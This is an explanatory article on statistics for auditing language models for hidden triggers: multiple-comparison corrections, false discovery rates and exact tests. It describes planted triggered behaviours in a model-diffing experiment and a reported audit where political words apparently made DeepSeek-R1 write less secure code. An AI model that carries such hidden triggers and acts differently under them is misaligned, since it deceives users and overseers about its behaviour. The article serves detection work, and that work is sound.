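# Correcting for multiple comparisons when auditing a model for many possible triggers

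## Testing many candidate triggers, and how many false ones to expect

A language model can behave well on nearly every input but badly on inputs that share some feature, such as a phrase, a language, a name or a setting. An auditor who suspects this but doesn't know the feature has little choice but to test many candidates, collecting some outputs with each feature present and some with it absent. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, a harmless feature will sometimes coincide with more misbehaviour than usual, and the auditor should expect more of these false alarms as the number of features tested grows. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons, or multiplicity. A correction for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many tests, so that false alarms stay within a limit the auditor chose beforehand.

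A candidate condition is a feature of the input that may change the model's behaviour. A trigger is a candidate condition that does change the rate of the behaviour under audit. Most candidates are not triggers, and the auditor does not know which ones are.

The security company CrowdStrike audited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to see whether politically sensitive words made it write less secure code. It ran 50 coding tasks under 121 trigger-word configurations, five times each, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. That makes 30,250 outputs, or 250 per configuration. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the share of outputs with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2% when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) placed the work in an industrial control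 system in Tibet. This was almost 50% higher than the baseline rate. The added words had no bearing on the coding tasks, so a model without political bias should have ignored them. But interpreting the 27.2% figure requires knowing how high the rate would be, by chance alone, in the worst of 121 harmless configurations.

### A search with planted answers

In an audit of a real model, nobody knows for certain which findings are false. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the correct answers in advance, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an informal research update. Model diffing means looking for differences in behaviour between two models, A and B. The team used an agent, a language model with tools, that writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, reads the answers and decides what to try next. The agent can request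 up to five samples at a time from each model, has at most ten turns, and sees only the models' final outputs. At the end, it must report either a difference and the condition under which it appears, or that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times in each experiment, starting each run from a different everyday request.

Earlier work mostly compared models on a fixed set of prompts. For example, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), both models answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with a separate 500 prompts for evaluation. A fixed set can easily miss a behaviour whose trigger rarely appears in it, so Google DeepMind let the agent choose its own prompts. But an agent that chooses its own prompts also decides, as it goes, how many hypotheses to try.

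To plant a difference, the team gave model A a hidden instruction to reply in French, to avoid the letter "e", or to write British instead of American English. Model A received the instruction only when a second language model, acting as a rater, had confirmed that the trigger was present in the prompt. The team did this because an instruction that is always in the context alters the outputs somewhat even where it does not apply, and the agent would then find real differences that nobody had intended.

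The team's seven triggers vary considerably in how easily an agent would come across them. All 50 starting prompts meet two of the trigger conditions, because they are in English and under 30 words long. Of the 50, 34 give a direct command, 22 contain a digit, and only 6 put text in quotation marks and 4 mention an animal. None contains a spelling error, so the agent had to come up with that condition on its own.

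A rater scored each finding out of 1, with half a point for the trigger and half for the behaviour. A narrower version of either earned a quarter. For example, an agent that reported "cats" when the trigger was "the prompt mentions an animal" would get a quarter for the trigger. The agents often solved the puzzle wholly or in part. One reported that model A answered English prompts in French when they were shorter than about 175 characters and in English when they were longer, which earned full marks for the 30-word trigger. In another case, the planted instruction was to use British spelling when the prompt contained spelling errors, but the agent reported that only model B acknowledged the name "Gemini" when asked whether it was Gemini. This scored nothing and may well have been a chance finding, since a correctly spelled question should not have activated the instruction.

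The agents were generally much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger, though Google DeepMind cautions that this may reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose.

The team also compared each agent with a near-identical one that could query only one model. It made the behaviours subtler for this test (answers about 10% longer, or Python code with the opposite indentation), because single-model auditors had often noticed the original ones. The agent with two models almost always scored higher. An auditor with only one model can get much the same benefit by comparing the model's outputs with and without the condition.

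Planted behaviours are a limited source of ground truth because a finding can be correct without matching what was planted. A further experiment used Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. The agents never found this planted behaviour, but they did find that the retrained model wrote shorter and plainer answers, and spot checks suggested that this was true.

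When models A and B are the same model, every difference an agent reports is false, so a perfect agent would report none in all 50 runs. Google DeepMind puts this result under the heading "Zero FPR" (false positive rate), but the text describes the rate only as low in general and expects that more work would lower it further, so it was presumably not zero.

The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical and to look for evidence against this "at the 5 percent significance level". They warn it about small samples and confirmation bias, but do not tell it to allow for the number of hypotheses it has tried. Suppose that each of the 50 runs tested exactly one hypothesis, with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the models were identical, the runs would produce 2.5 false findings on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. An agent that tried several hypotheses in its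 ten turns and reported whichever passed would produce more false findings.

### The test of one candidate

To test a single candidate trigger, the auditor collects n outputs with the condition and n matched outputs without it, which serve as the control group, and counts how many in each group show the misbehaviour. The results fit in a two-by-two table, with one row for each group and one column each for outputs that do and don't show the misbehaviour.

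| | Misbehaved | Did not misbehave | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | a | n − a | n |
| Without the condition (control arm) | b | n − b | n |

The null hypothesis is that the condition makes no difference, so both rows come from the same underlying rate. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a null hypothesis more generally, as the claim that the model under study belongs to a set of models that lack some behavioural property. A discovery is the rejection of that hypothesis. For example, a null hypothesis might be that the model exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. The paper contrasts a discovery with a striking example. A single alarming transcript shows that the model can produce such an output, but not whether the condition contributed to it.

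A test computes a p-value from the table, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who cares only about conditions that make misbehaviour more frequent will use a one-sided test, which counts only an excess in the top row as extreme. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis, and reports the candidate as a trigger, if the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance. This cut-off, usually 5%, is called the nominal level of the test. An ideal test rejects a true null hypothesis at a rate equal to its nominal level.

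The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real trigger of a given strength. The auditor chooses the nominal level, but power depends on how many outputs the auditor collects and how strongly the trigger acts.

A p-value describes what would happen if a candidate trigger had no effect, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the candidate has a 5% chance of being harmless. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) is mostly a criticism of this misreading. Calculating the probability that a reported effect is false also requires the power of the test and the fraction of candidates that are real triggers, neither of which appears in the two-by-two table.

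### Two hundred candidates

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor tests 200 candidate conditions. Four are real triggers, but the auditor does not know this. The model misbehaves in 10% of its outputs normally and in 60% under a real trigger. For each candidate, the auditor collects n outputs with the condition and n matched outputs without it, then runs a one-sided test.

Chance alone can make harmless candidates look like triggers. With n = 10 outputs per condition, a harmless candidate has about a 2.4% chance of producing three or more misbehaving outputs while the control produces none. That result would look interesting for a single candidate, but among 196 harmless candidates it should happen about five times.

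Suppose the auditor tests 200 candidates, of which 4 are real triggers, using an idealised test that rejects exactly 5% of true null hypotheses and has 80% power against the real triggers. (Tests on a handful of yes-or-no outputs don't reject at exactly the nominal level, but assuming they do keeps the arithmetic simple.) On average, the auditor will report 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 false triggers and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 real ones.

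| Expected number of candidates | Not reported | Reported as triggers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a trigger | 186.2 | 9.8 | 196 |
| Real trigger | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Total | 187.0 | 13.0 | 200 |

So the auditor reports about 13 triggers on average, of which 9.8 (75%) are false. The number of false ones varies from audit to audit, and if the tests are independent, it will be between 4 and 16 in about 97% of audits. Sampling more outputs per candidate would raise the power, but at a fixed 5% level the expected number of false ones would stay at 9.8.

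*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) uses a table of this form to define the errors possible across a whole set of tests. Here m is the number of hypotheses tested, R is the number rejected, and V is the number rejected wrongly. In the invented audit, m is 200, R is the length of the auditor's list, and V is the number of false triggers on it, which the auditor can't see.

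The family-wise error rate is the probability that the audit reports at least one false trigger (V ≥ 1). With 196 harmless candidates and independent tests, it is 1 − 0.95^196, or 99.996%, so only about one audit in 23,000 would avoid a false trigger. If all 200 candidates were harmless, it would be 1 − 0.95^200, which also rounds to 99.996%, and about one audit in 28,500 would avoid a false trigger.

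The false discovery rate is the expected share of false triggers among those reported, and the share counts as zero when the audit reports none:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

This is an average over imagined repetitions of the audit, and the share in any one audit may be higher or lower.

The 75% above approximates the false discovery rate. It is the ratio of two expected values, E(V)/E(R), while the false discovery rate is the expected value of the ratio. For independent tests, the exact false discovery rate here is 74%. The approximation is good because the list is nearly always long, but it can be very bad when lists are short or often empty. Benjamini and Hochberg rejected E(V)/E(R) as an alternative definition for a related reason. When every null hypothesis is true, it equals 1 no matter how strict the test is, so no procedure could control it.

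### When there is no trigger to find

Suppose none of the candidates is a real trigger. Then every rejection is false, so V equals R. The share of false triggers on the reported list is 0 if the list is empty and 1 otherwise. The false discovery rate is the average of this share. Because the share is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it is 1, which is the probability of reporting at least one false trigger. That probability is the family-wise error rate, so the two rates are equal in this case.

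When some triggers are real, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate differ. A list with one false trigger and nine real ones counts as a full error for the family-wise error rate, but contributes only one tenth to the false discovery rate. Since the share of false triggers on a list can't exceed 1, the false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise error rate. In the invented audit, the false discovery rate is 74% and the family-wise error rate is practically 100%. The gap is modest because so few of the triggers on the list are real.

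Google DeepMind's comparison of a model with itself is one example of the case without triggers. An auditor can also create this case from existing data, as Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) did in *Measurement Under Selection*. In a problem closely related to the trigger audit, they ask which properties of a question, such as its length, go with a higher rate of wrong answers, and they note that the strongest pattern among many may have arisen by chance. In one audit of 160 questions about linked tables, the error rate was 65% for questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% for the rest, a difference of 57.5 percentage points. The difference is large, but they point out that its size alone doesn't account for how many other properties were considered.

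Repantis and colleagues tested how often their procedure, JANUS, would report patterns where none exist. For each of three audits, they randomly shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, which breaks any link between errors and properties. The first stage of JANUS, which sets its threshold using randomly shuffled copies of the properties, selected at least one pattern in 11.0%, 9.9% and 23.0% of the repetitions. Because every selected pattern was false, these figures are both family-wise error rates and false discovery rates. The procedure aims to keep an estimated share of false patterns below 10%, but they acknowledge that this is not a guarantee. Much of the excess over 10% in the third audit came from using too few shuffled copies.

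### How much depends on the number of real triggers

The 75% comes from the rarity of real triggers in the invented audit, not from the 5% level itself. The same test would do much better on a list with a higher proportion of real triggers. The table varies only the number of real triggers, keeping 200 candidates, a 5% level and 80% power.

| Real triggers among 200 | Expected false reports | Expected real reports | Share of reports that are false |
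|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 86% |
| 4 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 75% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 36% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 80.0 | 6% |

Colquhoun gets the same percentages in two medical examples. In the first, 10,000 people take a screening test for mild cognitive impairment. About 100 of them have the condition, and a test with 80% sensitivity finds 80 of those. If the test also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 people without the condition, it produces 495 false positives, so 86% of the people who test positive don't have the condition. The second example is a thousand drug trials in which one drug in ten works, and 36% of the apparent successes are false.

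Colquhoun used the term "false discovery rate" when asking how to interpret one p-value from one experiment, and he says explicitly that his paper is not about multiple comparisons. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* (Colquhoun, 2015), he grants that the term may have been a mistake for that reason, and that "false-positive rate" might have been less confusing. A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't change the p-value of a single experiment, so it doesn't protect an auditor who tests one implausible candidate. The two problems look alike in a trigger audit because the auditor tests many candidates and most of them are implausible.

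An auditor cannot know which row of the table applies, because the audit is meant to find out how many triggers are real. But a search over phrases, names and settings with no particular theory behind it surely belongs near the top. Madras and colleagues' experiments on automated auditing methods support this, with false discovery rates from 0.4 to 0.95.

The first row also helps in judging whether a list of significant results is longer than chance would produce. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) ran 60 tests of whether particular kinds of prompt edit go with better or worse performance on particular kinds of task. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, whereas about three would be expected if no edit mattered. The excess suggests that some of the eleven effects were real, but it doesn't show which. Only two survived a correction for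 the 60 tests, and Gong and Wen call the others exploratory. For CrowdStrike's 121 configurations, the number expected by chance is about six.

These expected numbers hold even if the tests are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Testing 196 harmless candidates at the 5% level therefore yields 9.8 false triggers on average, even if many of the candidates are near-copies of one another. But near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, so some audits report a cluster of false triggers and others report hardly any. The family-wise error rate may then be well below the 99.996% expected for independent tests.

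### What counts as a test

All of this depends on m, the number of hypotheses in the family, which is the full set of candidates the auditor corrects over. This includes candidates that were dropped before the final report, because they had the same chance of a lucky result as those that stayed in, and any that got one would have been in the report.

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit glances through the outputs for all 200 candidates, picks the 20 with the largest differences, and formally tests only those at the 5% level. The list will again have about 13 entries, nearly 10 of them false, because picking the largest differences selects nearly all the harmless candidates that would have passed the test. Had the auditor picked the 20 without looking at the outputs, the expected number of false triggers would be at most one. Glancing through the outputs was effectively a test of all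 200 candidates, so the number of tests, m, is still 200.

The same goes for the different ways of testing one candidate. A condition such as "the user is a journalist" can be worded in many ways. Misbehaviour can also be measured in many ways, and a measure that gives a score needs a cut-off. TechRadar reports that the graders of DeepSeek-R1's code used a scale from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), so an auditor who wanted a yes-or-no outcome could choose among four cut-offs. Suppose the invented auditor tries three wordings, two measures and two cut-offs for each condition. That makes 12 tests per candidate and 2,400 in total. If the auditor reports a condition whenever any of its 12 tests succeeds, and the tests are independent, a harmless condition has up to a 46% chance of being reported. That would mean about 90 false triggers instead of 9.8. The 12 tests will share much of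 their data and so partly agree, which lowers the number, but the auditor can't easily tell by how much.

None of this requires bad faith. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, Krishnamachari (2026) gives the familiar rule that twenty tests on pure noise yield one significant result on average. He sees a deeper issue when the data guide the choice of metric, cut-off and subset, because the effective number of tests is then much larger than the number reported, even if the analyst ran only one test on each path actually taken. Gelman and Loken called this the garden of forking paths. Krishnamachari recommends committing to the metrics and cut-offs before running anything, and reporting every configuration, including the disappointing ones. For the invented auditor, fixing one wording, one measure and one cut-off beforehand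 reduces the family from 2,400 tests to 200.

Which tests to correct together as one family is partly a matter of judgement, and published studies of language models differ on it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of how to train models not to agree too readily with their users, treats all 166 reported tests as a single family, although they come from several experiments. It does so because the false discovery rate is a property of the entire set of comparisons in the paper. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, corrects across the word-level tests within each comparison, but not jointly across the nine domains, the models and the metrics. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive, which is also defensible as long as nobody later cites those patterns as findings.

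Benjamini and Hochberg divided the 40 hypotheses in a clinical trial of two heart attack treatments into four families, according to the question each group answered, and corrected for the 15 in the family that concerned cardiac and other events after treatment. Dividing hypotheses by question is reasonable if the questions really are different and the division does not depend on the results. This argument gives little support for dividing the candidates in a trigger audit, because all 200 bear on a single question, whether some condition makes the model misbehave. Splitting them afterwards into phrases, languages and names would only make m look smaller.

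It is harder to say what m is for an agent like Google DeepMind's. Its prompts to the two models are on record and can be counted, but the agent may form several hypotheses from a single batch of answers and drop most of them without writing them down.

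## Testing one candidate with few samples: exact conditional tests

The 5% test in the invented audit was an idealisation. A real test has to work from counts, such as 4 misbehaving outputs in 10 with the condition and none in 10 without it, and the auditor doesn't know how often the model normally misbehaves. The chance that a harmless candidate produces four or more misbehaving outputs with the condition and none without it depends on that normal rate. It is 0.45% if the rate is 10%, and 1.3% if the rate is 20%.

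Fisher's exact test does not require knowing the underlying rate of misbehavior. It holds the total number of misbehaving outputs fixed at the observed value and uses only how that total divides between the two arms. A test that computes its p-value from all the outcomes that share certain observed totals is called an exact conditional test.

### Fisher's test step by step

Let π be the normal rate of misbehaviour, and suppose the condition makes no difference. The chance of a misbehaving outputs with the condition and b without it is then

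P(a, b) = C(n, a) × C(n, b) × π^(a+b) × (1 − π)^(2n−a−b)

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. Write s for the total, a + b. Because all 2n outputs have the same rate, the chance of that total is

P(s) = C(2n, s) × π^s × (1 − π)^(2n−s)

Dividing P(a, b) by P(s) gives the chance of a once the total is known:

P(a | s) = C(n, a) × C(n, s − a) / C(2n, s)

The unknown rate has cancelled out, leaving the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes dealing cards. If 4 of 20 cards are marked and, after shuffling, 10 are dealt into a pile labelled "with the condition", the formula gives the chance that the pile contains any particular number of marked cards.

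For 4 of 10 against 0 of 10, the total is 4, and the chance that all four fall in the first arm is C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 = 0.043. This is the one-sided p-value, because no other table with a total of 4 has as large an excess in the first arm. For 7 of 10 against 0 of 10, the p-value is 120 / 77,520 = 0.0015. When the control arm also contains misbehavior, the auditor has to add the chances of the tables with a larger excess. For 5 of 10 against 1 of 10, the total is 6, and the p-value is the chance of 5 against 1 plus the chance of 6 against 0, or (2,520 + 210) / 38,760 = 0.070.

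Three misbehaving outputs against none give a p-value of 0.105 in Fisher's test, but a harmless candidate in the invented audit has only a 2.4% chance of producing three or more against none. The figures differ because the 2.4% relies on the 10% rate, which the auditor doesn't know, and includes the chance of getting at least three misbehaving outputs. Fisher's test doesn't use the rate, and it takes the total number of misbehaving outputs as given.

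Software often reports a two-sided p-value by default. For 4 against 0, that p-value would be 0.087, so an auditor who overlooks the setting would miss a candidate that passes the one-sided test. The test also assumes that the outputs are independent, which may not hold if many come from a single prompt.

### Few possible p-values

With a total of 4, the first arm can have only 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 misbehaving outputs, so the only possible p-values are 1, 0.957, 0.709, 0.291 and 0.043. At a cut-off of 0.05, the test rejects a harmless candidate with this total 4.3% of the time, because no possible p-value lies between 0.043 and 0.05. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2019) gives the general rule that, under a true null hypothesis, the chance of a p-value at or below u equals u if u is attainable and is less than u otherwise.

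The smallest possible p-value is 1 / C(2n, n), which occurs when every output with the condition misbehaves and no output without it does.

| Outputs per arm (n) | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.0040 |
| 8 | 0.000078 |
| 10 | 0.0000054 |

A test can't pass a cut-off below its smallest possible p-value, however strong the trigger. This limit becomes serious when correcting for 200 candidates lowers the cut-off. Even when the smallest p-value is low enough, the auditor will rarely obtain it. With n = 5, a trigger that causes misbehaviour in 60% of outputs has only a 4.6% chance of producing 5 misbehaving outputs with the trigger and 0 without it.

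Sampling more control outputs is a fairly easy way to obtain smaller p-values. If 3 of 10 outputs with the candidate trigger misbehave, the p-value is 0.105 when none of 10 control outputs misbehave and 0.030 when none of 20 do. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, makes the same point about medical trials, where untreated subjects are often easy to add.

### The actual size of a 5% test

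The actual size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis. For Fisher's test with n = 10, a nominal level of 5% and a 10% rate of misbehaviour in both arms, the actual size is about 0.45%, less than a tenth of the nominal level. The table shows what accounts for the difference.

| Misbehaving outputs in both arms | Chance of this total | Results that pass | Chance of passing, given this total |
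|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 86.7% | none | 0% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 4 against 0 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 5 against 0 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 6 against 0 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 6 against 1, 7 against 0 | 2.9% |
| 8 or more | 0.04% | various | 3.5% or less for totals of 8 to 12 |

In 87% of cases, a harmless candidate produces three or fewer misbehaving outputs across the arms, and no split of so few outputs gives a p-value below 0.05. In most of the remaining cases the total is 4 or 5, and the chance of passing is still below 5%. Averaged over all totals, weighted by their probability, the chance that a harmless candidate passes is 0.45%. Among the 196 harmless candidates, this test would produce about 0.9 false triggers on average, compared with 9.8 for the idealised test. The false-positive rate is this low because the sample is small, and it rises as n grows.

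Fixing the totals is only one cause of this gap. Yates gives the example of tossing a coin ten times to see whether it favours heads. A fair coin gives eight or more heads with probability 0.055 and nine or more with probability 0.011, so a test at the 5% level rejects a fair coin only 1.1% of the time. He concludes that anyone working with counts should report the p-value, not just whether it passed a conventional cut-off. An auditor with 200 candidates should do this too, but still needs a cut-off to decide which triggers to report.

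Yates also recommends a separate label for results that could not have been significant. His example is a wartime test of armour-piercing shot, in which testers fired samples from each new batch and from standard shot at the same plate. If nearly all the shots penetrated the plate, or nearly none did, the comparison gave no information about the batch, and Yates would have recorded "no verdict". In the invented audit, a candidate with three or fewer misbehaving outputs in total should get the same label. This would apply to 87% of the harmless candidates but only 2.4% of real triggers, so "no verdict" is some evidence that a candidate is harmless if triggers raise the misbehaviour rate to 60%. It is much weaker evidence against a trigger that raises the rate from 10% to 20%.

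### The dispute over fixing the totals

Fisher's test treats the total number of misbehaving outputs as fixed. Critics have long argued that it should not, because the auditor decides in advance only how many outputs to collect in each arm.

George Barnard made this argument in 1945 with a small example. Suppose all three outputs in one arm misbehave and none of the three in the other arm does. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1/20. But if the null hypothesis is true and the common rate is π, the chance of this result is π³(1 − π)³, which is at most 1/64, when π = 1/2. Barnard proposed using 1/64 instead. Tests like his, which allow the total number of misbehaving outputs to vary and take the largest probability over all possible rates, are called unconditional exact tests.

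Yates begins his reply by splitting the 1/64 into two factors. When π is one half, the chance that exactly three of the six outputs misbehave is 20/64, and given three, the chance that all of them are in the first arm is 1/20. The two sides disagree about whether the p-value should include the 20/64. Yates thinks it should not, because the total number of misbehaving outputs gives almost no information about whether the arms differ and only shows how sensitive the comparison was.

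He supports this with a bet. Two players deal five cards each from separate packs, and one of them bets that the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. If each card is equally likely to be red or black, the chance of winning is 5.5%. Revealing the total number of red cards in the ten changes that chance. It is 10.3% if the total is five, 2.4% if the total is four or six, and zero if the total is two or fewer, or eight or more. A player who ignores the total will lose money to one who uses it. Fisher reported in 1956 that Barnard had himself come to accept the conditional view.

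The main objection to Fisher's test is its low power. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, note that unconditional tests do not exceed their significance level and are generally more powerful in small and moderate samples. These tests let the total vary, which gives many more possible p-values, so their false positive rate can come closer to the nominal level.

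Boschloo's test is the best-known unconditional alternative to Fisher's. With n = 10 there are 121 possible tables. The auditor calculates Fisher's p-value for each and collects the tables whose p-value is at or below that of the observed table. For each possible rate of misbehaviour, the auditor then calculates the chance that a harmless candidate produces one of the collected tables. The largest of these chances is Boschloo's p-value. For 4 against 0 it is 0.021, about half of Fisher's 0.043.

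Barnard's later version, the CSM test, ranks tables one at a time, starting from the most extreme. It is slow to compute, but *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) cites a large comparison in which the CSM test had the highest average power.

The mid-p version of Fisher's test is much simpler. It adds half the probability of the observed table to the full probability of all more extreme tables. For 4 against 0, this halves the p-value from 0.043 to 0.022.

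| Test | Guarantees its level? | p for 3 against 0 | p for 4 against 0 | p for 5 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Yes | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| Boschloo | Yes | 0.058 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Fisher, mid-p | No | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.038 |

A test guarantees its level if its probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis never exceeds the cut-off, whatever the cut-off and the normal rate of misbehaviour. Fisher's, Barnard's and Boschloo's tests all meet this condition. Fay and Hunsberger call such tests "exact", even though the rate of false rejections may be below the cut-off. The mid-p test has no such guarantee, but in a study Fay and Hunsberger describe, its rate of false rejections at the 5% level typically stayed at or below 5% in 90 to 95% of the 3,125 combinations of sample size and rate examined.

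In the invented audit with n = 10, Boschloo's test and the mid-p test happen to reject the same tables at the 5% level. Both detect a real trigger 79% of the time, compared with 66% for Fisher's test. At a 10% misbehavior rate, their actual size is 0.51%, hardly more than Fisher's 0.45%. It is this low because Boschloo's test must keep its size at or below 5% for every possible rate, and its size peaks at about 4.5% when the model misbehaves in roughly 40 to 45% of its outputs. The size of Fisher's test never exceeds 2.1% with this many samples.

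The extra power comes largely from results such as 5 against 1. Among harmless candidates with six misbehaving outputs in total, 7% will show an excess at least this large, so Fisher's test does not reject at the 5% level. Boschloo's test does, and it still keeps the overall rate of false rejections within 5% because they are rarer than that or impossible at other totals. Yates would object that evidence about this candidate shouldn't depend on totals that didn't occur, which is reasonable when interpreting a single table by itself. But an auditor who screens 200 candidates wants to limit false triggers across the whole audit, whichever totals they come from. Boschloo's test therefore seems the better default, provided the auditor chooses it before seeing the results.

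The mid-p test is harder to recommend here. The reassuring figures for it are for a 5% cut-off, but correcting for many candidates requires much smaller cut-offs, where the test may behave differently. Fay and Hunsberger recommend it only where a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate is not vital. They also describe an unconditional test that uses the mid-p test's ranking of tables and restores this guarantee.

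Another refinement, from Berger and Boos, suits an auditor who has good reason to think the normal rate is low. The auditor looks for the worst case only within a confidence interval for the rate, rather than across all possible rates, and adds to the p-value the chance that the interval misses the true rate. This chance has to be far below the cut-off, or no candidate could pass.

Deciding borderline cases at random can make the test's actual size exactly equal to the nominal level. *Nearest Neighbor Methods for Testing Reflexivity and Species-Correspondence* describes such a correction, due to Tocher, among its variants of Fisher's test. With 3 against 0 in the invented audit, the auditor would draw a random number and report a trigger 47.5% of the time. Few people would accept such an audit. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, two researchers who apply a randomised test to the same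 data have a 42% chance of reaching opposite conclusions.

### Paired prompts

An auditor often sends the same prompt twice, once with the condition and once without. Some prompts provoke misbehaviour far more than others, and pairing removes this variation from the comparison.

The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts on which the two outputs differ. If both outputs misbehave, or neither does, the pair gives no indication of which way the condition pushes. If only one misbehaves and the condition has no effect, it is equally likely to be either one, as in a coin toss. Suppose that d prompts show a change, and that in c of them the misbehaviour appears only with the condition. The one-sided p-value is the chance of c or more heads in d tosses:

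p = [C(d, c) + C(d, c + 1) + … + C(d, d)] / 2^d

If all d changes are in the same direction, the p-value is 2^−d. Four changes give 0.0625, five give 0.031 and seven give 0.0078, so an auditor needs at least five changes to get below a 5% cut-off.

Suppose an auditor tests 20 prompts, each with and without the condition. The model misbehaves on 8 of them in both cases, on 6 only with the condition, and on the other 6 in neither case. Fisher's test compares the 14 of 20 prompts that produce misbehaviour with the condition to the 8 of 20 that do so without it, and gives a p-value of 0.055. McNemar's test counts six changes, all in the same direction, and gives 0.016. The eight prompts that always provoke misbehaviour obscure the effect in Fisher's test, but McNemar's test excludes them.

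Pairing outputs by prompt reduces power when the prompts are all much alike. If every prompt in the invented audit has a 10% rate of misbehaviour without the trigger and 60% with it, McNemar's test on ten pairs detects the trigger 55% of the time at the 5% level, while Fisher's test on the same number of outputs detects it 66% of the time. Pairing is therefore better suited to prompts that differ widely in how readily they provoke misbehaviour.

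Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and favoured the mid-p version over the exact conditional one, which they considered too conservative. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) follows this advice in its comparisons, while acknowledging that the mid-p test's false positive rate can exceed its nominal level. For example, if a condition changes four outputs, all in the same direction, the mid-p value is 0.031, which passes a 5% cut-off. But a harmless condition that changes four outputs will change all four in that direction 6.25% of the time.

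### Groups of prompts

Sometimes the auditor can't pair individual prompts but can sort them into groups, such as coding tasks and ordinary conversation. If misbehaviour rates differ between the groups and the arms contain the groups in different proportions, a pooled test can give a false positive.

For example, suppose the arm with the condition has 12 coding prompts and 4 conversational ones, and the control arm has 4 coding prompts and 12 conversational ones. In both arms, the model misbehaves on three quarters of the coding prompts and none of the conversational ones. The condition therefore makes no difference within either type of prompt, but the pooled counts are 9 of 16 against 3 of 16, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.033.

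A stratified exact test fixes the totals separately within each group, adds up the misbehaving outputs with the condition across groups, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a sum at least that large. In the example, the conversation prompts contribute nothing because none of their outputs misbehaved. Among the coding prompts, 12 of 16 outputs misbehaved, and the chance that at least 9 of those 12 would come from the 12 prompts with the condition is 0.73, so there is no longer evidence of a trigger.

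To combine evidence from several groups, the auditor uses the hypergeometric distribution in each group and adds up the probabilities of all combinations of results that reach the observed sum. Suppose two groups each have five outputs per arm, and the results are 3 against 0 in one group and 2 against 0 in the other. Given each group's total, these results have probabilities of 1/12 and 2/9. No other combination has a sum as large as five, so the p-value is the product, 0.019. Neither group alone would pass a 5% cut-off. McNemar's test is the special case in which every prompt forms its own group, with one output in each arm.

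### Free-text outputs and random shuffles

All these tests require a yes-or-no judgement of each output. An auditor may instead have a severity score, or may want to know whether the text has changed at all. Permutation tests handle both cases. If the condition has no effect, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, so the auditor can shuffle them to see how large a difference arises by chance. Fisher's test is a permutation test whose statistic is the number of misbehaving outputs in one arm, and the hypergeometric formula gives its result without any shuffling.

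Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply the idea to free text. They draw k outputs from the original prompt and k from the altered one, and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate the similarities between pairs of original outputs, and those between original and altered outputs. If the alteration has no effect, the two sets of similarities should have similar distributions. They measure the difference between these distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure that gives a single number.

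To obtain a p-value, they pool the 2k outputs, split them at random into two halves, recalculate the divergence, and repeat this B times. If the shuffled divergence is at least as large as the real one in r of the B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

The method shuffles the outputs rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an output are correlated and can't be exchanged freely. The shuffles need no new outputs, so they avoid further model queries, which usually use the most resources.

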